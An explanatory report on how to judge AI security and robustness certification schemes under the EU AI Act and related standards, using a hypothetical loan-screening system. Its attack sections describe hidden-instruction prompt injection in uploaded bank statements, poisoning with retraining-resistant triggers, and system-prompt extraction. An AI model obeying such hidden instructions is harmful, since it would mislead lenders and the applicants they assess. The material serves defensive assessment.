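# Judging whether AI security and robustness standards and certification schemes work

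## What a security certificate for an AI system says and who issues it

A security certificate for an AI system is a statement by an independent assessor that the system, or the organisation behind it, meets published requirements for withstanding errors and attacks. Standards bodies, governments and private firms are introducing certification schemes, most of which are too new to have a record of results. Certificates are hard to interpret largely because of their vocabulary. For example, "robust" may cover accidents but not attacks, and "assessed" may mean that the seller checked its own work.

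In a hypothetical example, a software company sells banks an AI system that screens loan documents. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and tax forms. One model turns the scans into text and looks for signs of forgery. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions, then compares the figures and recommends that the bank approve the loan, refuse it or pass the file to a loan officer. Because the system helps to judge whether a person can repay, it would count as high-risk under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

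### Accidents and attacks

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing as intended when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or because of an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives an example of an accidental change, in which a new X-ray machine produces images that look different from those the model was trained on, and the model's outputs may change. The loan system would have the same problem if a bank stopped scanning papers in its branches and let applicants photograph them at home. A system's own decisions can also distort its training data. If the company retrains the loan system only on approved loans, the data won't show which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

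AI cybersecurity is the resistance of an AI system to deliberate attempts to alter its behaviour, degrade it or extract protected information. Resistance to attack can therefore be called either cybersecurity or robustness, and legal and technical usage differ. In the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues conclude that "robustness" in the AI Act covers only unintentional causes, whereas machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to attack. They also point to a clash with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts accidents as cyberthreats too. This matters because a certificate under the 2019 law can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A buyer who reads "robust" in a European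 document should ask whether anyone tested the system against an attacker.

### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it misbehave, obtain private information or, with models that generate text or images, use the system in ways its owner forbids.

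An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. In well-known cases, altered images have caused vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A loan applicant might add faint specks to the scan of a forged payslip. A loan officer would not notice the specks, but they would cause the forgery detector to accept the payslip.

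Poisoning happens earlier, while the provider is building the model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. A fraud ring might bribe a contractor who labels training documents to mark forgeries that carry a certain letterhead as genuine, and the finished system would then accept documents with that letterhead. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model or with a ready-made component. The loan company might download a free document-reading model in which a stranger has planted a hidden trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such triggers survived further training by the company that adopted the model, so retraining on clean documents may not remove them.

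Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the hostile instruction. For example, a loan officer who wants to help a friend might tell the system to disregard the bank's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in material that the system reads. An applicant could hide an instruction to recommend approval in a bank statement by writing it in white text on the white background, and the loan officer who opens the file would not notice it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, defines the two kinds separately. Testers also have to treat them separately, because typing hostile messages into the chat box doesn't test whether the system follows instructions hidden in a document.

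In an extraction attack, an attacker may use well-chosen questions to get the loan system to repeat a former applicant's address from its training data, or to reveal the confidential instructions the company wrote for it. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. A competitor may instead try to extract details of the model itself. Researchers have worked out unpublished internal dimensions of commercial language models using only queries.

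An ordinary break-in, such as a thief entering the bank's server with a stolen password, belongs to none of these classes. It exploits a weakness in conventional IT security, which CEN-CENELEC leaves outside the scope of the draft standard. A system could therefore comply fully with the standard and still run on a badly protected server.

### Standards, assessments and assessors

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or test methods. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it. Conformity assessment is the procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Its vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The document defines testing as determining a characteristic of an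 object by a set procedure, and an audit as gathering information about the object and comparing it with the requirements. Sending the loan system hostile documents is a test, while reading the company's records of how it deals with them is an audit, and the two can produce quite different results.

The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. When the loan company checks its own product, the assessment is first-party, even if the company hires an outside consultant who works under its control. When a bank checks the product before buying it, the assessment is second-party. ISO/IEC also counts assessments by others with a user's interest in the product as second-party, including consumer groups and regulators who protect the public. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. Only a third-party assessment can lead to certification,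 while a provider's own statement of conformity is called a declaration. Neither a certificate nor a declaration is a legal guarantee by itself.

The EU's AI Act defines the CE marking as a provider's own indication that a system conforms, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Buyers easily mistake the marking for an outside assessor's seal. A notified body, by contrast, is a third-party assessor that a national authority has designated for work under EU law.

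Assessors also have to be checked. Accreditation is an oversight body's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. The oversight body often gets its authority from a government, but under the ISO/IEC definitions that authority can also come from contracts, market acceptance or the scheme's owner, which may be a trade association or even one of the assessors. Readers therefore learn little from the word "accredited" unless they know who granted the accreditation and for what work. For example, a laboratory accredited to test office networks may never have attacked a language model.

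A certification scheme is the whole arrangement: requirements, assessment method, assessors, certificate, later checks and withdrawal.

### One product from requirement to later checks

Suppose the loan company applies for certification under a hypothetical scheme that requires, among other things, that instructions in a loan applicant's documents not change the system's recommendation. Before testing this, the laboratory needs a threat model, a statement of what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can do. It assumes an applicant who wants a loan, can upload any file the bank accepts, and has learned from a former employee how the company's filter for hidden text works.

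The testers prepare 400 bank statements containing hidden instructions written to get past that filter. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Six of the statements change the recommendation from refusal to approval, an attack success rate of 1.5%. The scheme allows up to 2%, so the system passes.

A system's fraud success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per fraudster, because a persistent fraudster can try again with a new document. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%.

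A reviewer then considers whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, and the certifier decides to grant the company its certificate. The certificate's scope is release 3.2 of the loan system in a stated configuration. CEN-CENELEC defines a configuration as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. A bank that rewrites the system prompt to suit its own lending rules is therefore using a configuration the laboratory did not test, perhaps without knowing it.

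In later checks, called surveillance, the assessor repeats some of the work to find out whether the certificate still holds. If the company replaces the language model with a newer one after eight months, the certifier can test the new release, suspend the certificate for a time or withdraw it. EU law has a related concept, the substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and that the result may change once somebody invents a better attack, so even an unchanged product needs new tests.

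Researchers use the similar term "certified robustness" for something unrelated to security certificates. It is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change for any input within a stated range. The guarantee comes from a proof about the model and involves no assessor or certificate.

### What an assessor can certify

The loan company could have obtained a certificate without anyone attacking its product. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists management systems, processes, products and people among the things assessors certify. A certificate for a person covers that person's skills and does not show how a given system behaves under attack.

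A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its work. The international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor would check whether the loan company has put someone in charge of security risks, and whether it keeps records and acts on them. A certificate for a development process relates more directly to the product, because the auditor checks, for instance, that the company traces the origin of its training data and tests every release before shipping it. Only a product certificate covers the behaviour of a particular version, such as release 3.2.

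Sellers can advertise any of these as "certified secure AI", though the evidence behind them differs. A system from a well-run company can still follow instructions hidden in a bank statement, and a careless company can pass the test with one release, then undo the defence in the next. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the AI Act addresses harm to individuals. It calls for standards that cover the product as well as the organisation.

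There is a similar gap between a model and a system. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to whole systems, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly study models. The supplier of the language model in the loan product may have excellent test results, but they do not cover the scanning software, the filter or the link to the bank's records, any of which may add or remove a way for an attacker to get in.

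### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

In the EU, following a standard can also have a legal effect. The AI Act sets only general duties for high-risk systems, such as "an appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognised European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, write the standards for the AI Act. According to the Commission, it sends a request, the committees draft and publish the standard, and Commission staff then review whether the text accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

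That citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that following the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. The loan company can then answer a regulator by showing that it followed the standard, rather than having to argue about what "appropriate" means.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission requested separate specifications for robustness and for cybersecurity, so a provider that follows one cannot assume it has met the requirements for the other. According to the JRC brief, a document that contains only guidance cannot support the presumption.

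The presumption is also not evidence that attacks fail. In the draft cybersecurity standard, which went out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC says the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the same standard while having rather different defences.

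### Four questions about any scheme

Someone who has to decide how much weight a certificate deserves can work through these questions in order:

1. Is the scheme finished and operating? A draft standard, or a scheme with no working assessors, cannot yet support a certificate.
2. Does the system meet the scheme's requirements? The answer depends on the wording of the requirements, the evidence, the assessor and the version that the bank actually runs.
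3. Do the scheme's tests measure real robustness? Claimed robustness is the level of resistance that a provider or certificate states or implies. Demonstrated robustness is the level that independent tests of the system in use support, with the uncertainty stated, and it may be a good deal lower.
4. Does certification reduce harm? Banks with the certified product might lose less money to forged applications than they would have lost without the scheme, or they might lose just as much, because fraudsters switched to a method that nobody tested.

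## Establishing how far a scheme has developed

A scheme can have a name, a logo and a launch event before it has a testing method. The European standards for the AI Act are at different stages. The standard on quality management is finished and has legal effect, the one on cybersecurity is a draft, and the one on robustness is a newly opened project. A sales brochure could list all three as if they were equally developed. A bank that wants to verify such a claim can work through seven yes-or-no checks, and should count a "yes" only when someone can produce a dated document to support it.

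### The seven checks

1. Is the text final? A draft can still change, so a claim to meet one refers to requirements that may later disappear. The buyer should note the edition as well as the number.
2. Is there a published test method? A requirement sets out what the provider must achieve. A test method tells the assessor which attacks to try, how often, and what counts as failure. Without one, two laboratories could examine the same loan system and reach opposite results.
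3. Are there accredited assessors? The accreditation has to cover this scheme and this kind of AI system.
4. Has anyone obtained a certificate? The first certificates show that the procedure works from application to decision. For the number issued, the only good source is the register of the scheme or certifier, because press releases tend to mix certificates with applications and customers.
5. Does the scheme publish refusals and withdrawals? Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have sound products. If the scheme certifies all 100, a buyer of a certified product has the same 60% chance of getting a sound one as before. If it turns away 30 of the 40 weak products and, by mistake, 3 of the sound ones, then 57 of the 67 certified products are sound, or 85%. Outsiders can't tell these two schemes apart unless they can see the refusals. Applicants often repair faults before the final decision, so the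 number that failed at the first attempt is more informative still.
6. Does the assessor re-test routinely? A "yes" needs a fixed interval and some new attacks in each round. Repeating last year's test shows only that the product still withstands last year's attacks.
7. Are there outcome data? These are records of incidents or losses among certified systems and among comparable systems without a certificate. All the earlier checks concern the scheme's machinery, and a scheme could pass every one of them without preventing any fraud.

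Schemes tend to reach these stages in this order, though assessors are sometimes accredited before the standards exist. A "no" can mean that a scheme is young or that its owner never intended to certify anything.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the Act lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Providers whose systems keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, such as the loan system learning only from approved applicants.

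The text on the European Commission's page contains no thresholds. A provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require it to publish an attack success rate. A bank could therefore learn from the instructions how often a loan system gets ordinary applications wrong, but not how often a hidden instruction changes its recommendation.

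The Act leaves benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness to later work, which the Commission has to encourage. The answer to the second check is therefore "no" for Article 15 by itself.

### Who may assess a high-risk system

Most kinds of high-risk use on the Act's main list, Annex III, need no outside assessor. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex do their own assessment, without a notified body. Judging whether a person can repay a loan falls under point 5, so the loan company would do its own assessment.

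The Act calls the procedure internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. The loan company could complete all of these without any outsider testing the system with a hostile bank statement. The company could still pay for an independent test, and a bank could require one by contract.

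Biometric systems, under point 1, have stricter rules. A provider that has applied the harmonised standards may choose between assessing itself (internal control) and using a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards do not exist, if it applied them only in part, or, for the restricted part, if a standard was published with a restriction. The Commission can also issue common specifications to substitute for missing standards. No harmonised standard yet covers robustness or cybersecurity, so if the rules applied today, providers of biometric systems would generally need outside assessment. Finishing the standards may therefore reduce independent assessment, because providers that follow them in full could then assess themselves.

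A notified body's involvement also has limits. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later monitors the quality management system. A buyer should ask whether the body also ran its own attacks on the AI system.

AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, rewrote this part of Article 43. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Including a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer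 to hire a notified body. The Commission's page for Article 43 shows the old wording, with a notice that the law has changed, and the new wording is in the amending regulation.

Article 43 also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. This falls short of routine re-testing, because only a change in the product triggers a new assessment. If the loan system stays the same while attackers invent a better way of hiding instructions, Article 43 does not require a new assessment.

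The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence on whether self-assessment works could therefore change who assesses the loan system.

### Finding an assessor for the AI Act

The testing company DEKRA announced before August 2026 that it was the first organisation accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits. Accreditation is separate from designation as a notified body, so a buyer should look for both.

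A notified body's designation is also limited in scope. The amending regulation introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess. Some codes refer to the use, such as emotion recognition, and others to the technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, those that process text, generative AI, and emerging types including AI agents. A body with only the image code would have no authority to assess a product built on a large language model.

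Notified bodies already working under the product laws may assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws if earlier checks covered certain requirements for their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply to most systems on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the loan system, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they made the change mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

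A provider that has lawfully placed even one unit of a type and model on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The loan company could release its product in November 2027 and sell the same design to banks in 2029. If it replaced the language model in the meantime, it would probably lose the exemption, though the regulation does not address that case explicitly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. There is no such deadline for systems sold to private buyers, so a bank needs to ask when the design first went on sale.

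The regulation also makes more visible a second route to meeting the cybersecurity requirement, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers it. Standards for this route are only beginning to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November. The route does not cover robustness, so a provider that uses it must still show separately that the system copes with accidents and faults.

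The closest thing to outcome data under the Act will come from post-market monitoring, in which providers track how their systems perform after sale. The Commission was going to impose a common template for the monitoring plan, but the amending regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers flexibility, but incident rates may be hard to compare across products if each company records different things.

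### Where the European standards stand

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records that the committees missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By the time of the update, they had completed one standard and were still developing the rest.

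The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises, documents and controls its work over a product's life, as Article 17 of the Act requires. It does not cover how well a given release resists attack, so the slogan "This standard changes everything", in CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, overstates its scope.

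The cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft, as the "pr" in its number indicates. It has a chapter on testing, but its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. According to its catalogue entry, it opened for comment by national standards bodies and the public (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. The entry gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

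Such forecasts are unreliable in both directions. While CEN and CENELEC's quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, was at enquiry, its entry listed a forecast publication date of 31 January 2027. The committees adopted it more than six months before that date. The standard's actual progress is a better guide. It went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and the Commission cited it 349 days later. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in late April 2027, about seven months before the high-risk rules apply to the loan system. This estimate rests on a single case, and the Commission could object to the text.

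Robustness is harder to find, because CEN and CENELEC have rearranged the series it belongs to, prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". Accuracy and robustness used to share Part 2. The catalogue entry in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from the Serbian standards institute, still has that title, with stage dates in January and May 2026. The list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), published in Luxembourg in July, gives Part 2 as transparency. Combining the catalogues produces this picture:

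- Part 1, logging, went to enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).
- Part 2, transparency, has a draft that the German standards institute DIN dates January 2027.
- Part 3, human oversight, was in development in July 2026.
- Part 4, accuracy, became a separate project on 4 August 2026, and DIN lists no draft. The scope statement in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions accuracy alone.
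- Part 5, robustness, also began on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for it gives a project number and a contact person but no draft.

DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft for sale, but the abstract underneath describes transparency. A buyer who searched only by title could wrongly conclude that a robustness draft exists.

If Part 5 takes as long as EN 18286 did from enquiry to citation, it would have to reach enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. No draft is listed, so that looks unlikely. The loan company may well have to show, without a harmonised standard, that its system is robust.

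Two other drafts will affect how assessors work. CEN and CENELEC's risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026, according to its cover. Portail Qualité lists prEN 18285, a framework for conformity assessment, as in development.

### Skipping the formal vote

A European standard normally goes through two rounds of voting. In the first, called the enquiry, national standards bodies vote and send comments. The committee revises the draft in response, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised text.

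In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry result for a draft is positive, the committees can publish it without a formal vote. The boards also asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts, which then go to the working groups for final comments. The measures were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

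When the committees skip the vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, which they start work on straight after publication. Suppose a testing laboratory points out during the enquiry that a requirement on hidden instructions is too vague to test. The committee could correct the wording before the vote under the usual procedure, but under the accelerated one the vague wording could go into the first edition, and the Commission could cite that edition before the second one is ready. A provider could then gain the presumption of conformity by meeting a requirement that the committee already knew was too vague.

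Buyers should therefore find out what the enquiry comments criticised. They can also expect an enquiry draft to resemble the first edition more closely than usual.

The measure makes the shortcut optional. CEN's catalogue entry for *EN 18286* (2026) lists a stage named "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval", dated 11 June 2026, which suggests that the quality management standard went to a formal vote.

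CEN and CENELEC argue that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and describe the measure as temporary. A non-governmental organisation had already complained in July 2025 that the Commission did too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could press the standards bodies to be more open. That review matters more when there has been no formal vote, because the Commission's staff are then the last people to examine the text before it gains legal effect.

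### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has completed an AI security standard, EN 304 223. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), it contains 13 principles covering five stages of a system's life, from design to end of life. It draws on British government guidance and began as a technical specification. It became a full European Standard after consultation with national standards bodies from more than 30 countries. The Estonian edition is valid from 31 December 2025, according to the catalogue entry in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025).

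ETSI presents EN 304 223 as support for the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the Estonian entry lists "None" under directives or regulations. The term "European Standard" refers to how ETSI approved the text and does not mean that the Commission has cited it. Without a citation, a provider that follows the standard gets no presumption of conformity, although it may use that work as part of its own evidence.

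A separate document, TS 104 216, is meant to set out how to assess conformity with EN 304 223. Wired-Gov, which carries British government announcements, described it as still in development when the standard came out. Until ETSI finishes it, two consultants who confirm a company's claim to follow the standard's 13 principles may mean different things. Buyers should check that TS 104 216 has been published before they accept any statement that a product "passed" EN 304 223.

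### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, was finalized in 2023, and companies can be certified to it. In January 2025, for example, the AI developer Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate from Schellman, an accredited certifier.

The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, which may be one department or product line. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with yearly audits in between. These routine audits do not involve repeated attacks on a product.

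ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that carry out the audits. Portail Qualité lists the 2025 edition as published, two years after the standard the auditors use. A certificate from 2024 therefore predates the dedicated rules for its auditors, so a bank could ask the supplier whether the certifier's accreditation now covers ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, was still in development in July 2026.

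### Guidance documents

ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, was a draft in 2025. It gives guidance and contains no requirements that an assessor could certify a product against. "Aligned with ISO/IEC 27090" on a product page is therefore the supplier's own description, and would remain so even if the final text were published.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't certify AI systems either. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI and helps organisations decide what to protect first. NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular situations, such as a company using a generative model or running AI agents. It published its plan for the overlays in August 2025. A contract or government purchasing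 rule can make an overlay binding, and an auditor could then check the controls, but the report would belong to whoever commissioned it.

ETSI has mapped its own requirements to the NIST profile. A mapping like this helps companies avoid duplicate paperwork, but it adds no test results, and a product that meets one document does not automatically meet the other.

### Newer and private schemes

The British Standards Institution (BSI) schemes date from October 2026, and two months is too short to build a meaningful record of re-testing or outcomes. BSI is the United Kingdom's national standards body and also sells certification, so a document with its name on it may relate to a national standard, a company's certification service or both. A bank that receives a BSI certificate should check whether the certificate covers a management system, a process or a product, and whether an accreditation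 body has assessed BSI for that particular scheme.

HITRUST, a US company that built its business on data protection in health care, added an AI security certification in late 2024. It covers a deployed AI system and the controls around it, and customers get it together with one of HITRUST's general security certifications. HITRUST approves the firms that carry out the assessments, reviews their work, and decides whether to issue the certificate.

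AIUC-1 is a 2025 standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It covers the agent as a product and calls for technical tests at least every quarter, which makes it the clearest case here of routine re-testing. The link to insurance could also produce outcome data, because insurers have to record the claims they pay. But the company earns more when more businesses want its certificate, so buyers need to see the figures themselves, not only a marketing summary.

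### The checks applied in December 2026

A scheme meets the second check in the table only if it has a published method of testing how well an AI system withstands errors or attacks, so an audit of an organisation does not count. "Unclear" means that the buyer has to ask the scheme's owner, and a dash means that the document is guidance without a certificate.

| Scheme and what it covers | 1. Final text | 2. Test method | 3. Accredited assessors | 4. Certificates issued | 5. Refusals or withdrawals published | 6. Routine re-testing | 7. Outcome data |
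|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286: provider's quality management | Yes, July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No, high-risk rules not yet in application |
| prEN 18282: cybersecurity of high-risk AI | No, enquiry draft of May 2026 | No, draft only | No | No | No | No | No |
| prEN 18229-5: robustness | No, project begun 4 August 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
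| AI Act, outside assessment of biometric systems | No, law final but standards incomplete | No | Yes, DEKRA, 2026; designation is separate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No, rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223: baseline AI security | Yes, December 2025 | No, TS 104 216 in development in January 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC 42001: AI management system | Yes, 2023 | No | Yes, with auditor rules from 2025 | Yes, by January 2025 | Unclear | No, yearly audits only | Unclear |
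| ISO/IEC 27090: guidance on AI threats | Draft in 2025; later status unclear | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| NIST profile and overlays: guidance on controls | Profile in draft, December 2025; later status unclear | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| BSI schemes of October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No, two months old | No, two months old |
| HITRUST AI security: deployed system and its controls | Yes, 2024 | Unclear | Yes, approved by HITRUST | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
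| AIUC-1: AI agent | Yes, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, approved by the scheme's owner | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, quarterly | Unclear |

The fifth and seventh columns contain no "yes". Before signing, the bank can ask a supplier that holds one of these certificates for the missing answers. If a scheme publishes neither its refusals nor its outcomes, the bank has little reason to pay more for a product it certifies.

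Several entries will soon be out of date. The cybersecurity draft could become a standard in January 2027, which would change the first column of its row and perhaps the second. The other columns would take longer to change, because accreditation bodies can't assess laboratories against the standard until its text is finished, and laboratories need customers before they can issue or refuse certificates.

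## Reading a standard for requirements that can be tested

Even a final, widely used standard may contain few requirements that an assessor could check by testing a product. Most requirements in AI security standards are to have a process, keep a document, carry out a test, or reach a stated level. A bank that sorts a standard's requirements into these four kinds can see how much it could learn about the loan system from a certificate.

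### Four kinds of requirement

Applicants may hide instructions in their bank statements, and a standard could deal with this in four ways:

1. The provider shall have a procedure for managing the risk of hidden instructions. An assessor can interview staff, follow a few cases through the procedure and conclude that the company has a routine and uses it. The routine may still be a poor one.
2. The provider shall document its measures against hidden instructions. The assessor can conclude that the document exists, is up to date and matches the product.
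3. The provider shall test the system with documents that contain hidden instructions. The assessor can conclude that the company ran the test. Even if every attack succeeded, the company has met the requirement.
4. Hidden instructions shall change the recommendation in at most 2% of the test documents. The assessor can conclude that this release reached the level against those documents.

An assessor can reject a product for resisting attacks badly only if the requirement sets a level the product must meet. That level can be a percentage or a yes-or-no condition. For example, an assessor can check the requirement "The language model shall have no access to the payment system" by looking at the model's permissions.

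Requirements for processes and documents are still useful, because a company with a good procedure may notice a new attack and repair the product before the next assessment. But a standard that contains only these requirements can support only a certificate about the company, not its product.

In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a provider can ignore every "should" and still conform. Words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "where possible" let the provider decide what they mean in practice, unless the standard explains how to decide.

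The European Commission looks for similar things when it reviews draft harmonised standards, according to the checklist it described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

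### The chain of reasoning in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, may well determine what "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity means for the loan system. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, but the public can see only the headings of clauses 4 to 12 and the annexes.

The headings set out a chain that the provider has to work through. It determines the relevant circumstances (clause 6), identifies vulnerabilities (clause 7) and threats (clause 8), decides which risks are relevant (clause 9), and then selects and implements measures (clause 10). For the loan system, part of the chain might look like this:

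- Circumstance: applicants upload their own files, so strangers control part of what the language model reads.
- Vulnerability: the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
- Threat: an applicant hides an instruction to recommend approval.
- Risk: the bank lends to people it would have refused, with a certain probability and a certain loss.
- Measure: the system removes invisible text before the model reads the file.

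An assessor can check each link against the next. If the company lists hidden instructions as a threat but has no measure against them, the gap is visible on paper. A mistake in the stated circumstances is harder to find. If the company writes that trained bank staff supply all the documents, it may never list hidden instructions as a threat, choose a measure against them or run a test, and its paperwork will still be consistent. The assessor should therefore compare the stated circumstances with how banks actually use the product.

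How a standard defines risk also matters. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines cybersecurity risk with a note about harm to an organisation, although it also contains the AI Act's broader definition of risk. If an attacker extracts the addresses of a bank's former applicants, the applicants may suffer more than the bank. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

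Clause 10 has the same five headings for each of five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The headings are prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and "control" as limiting their consequences over time. Applied to hidden instructions, the structure might produce these measures:

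- Prevent: remove invisible text from uploaded files.
- Detect: compare the text a person would see on the page with the text the model received.
- Respond: stop the application and alert the bank.
- Resolve: repair the filter and re-examine loans that the system recommended earlier.
- Control: require a loan officer to approve every loan above a set amount.

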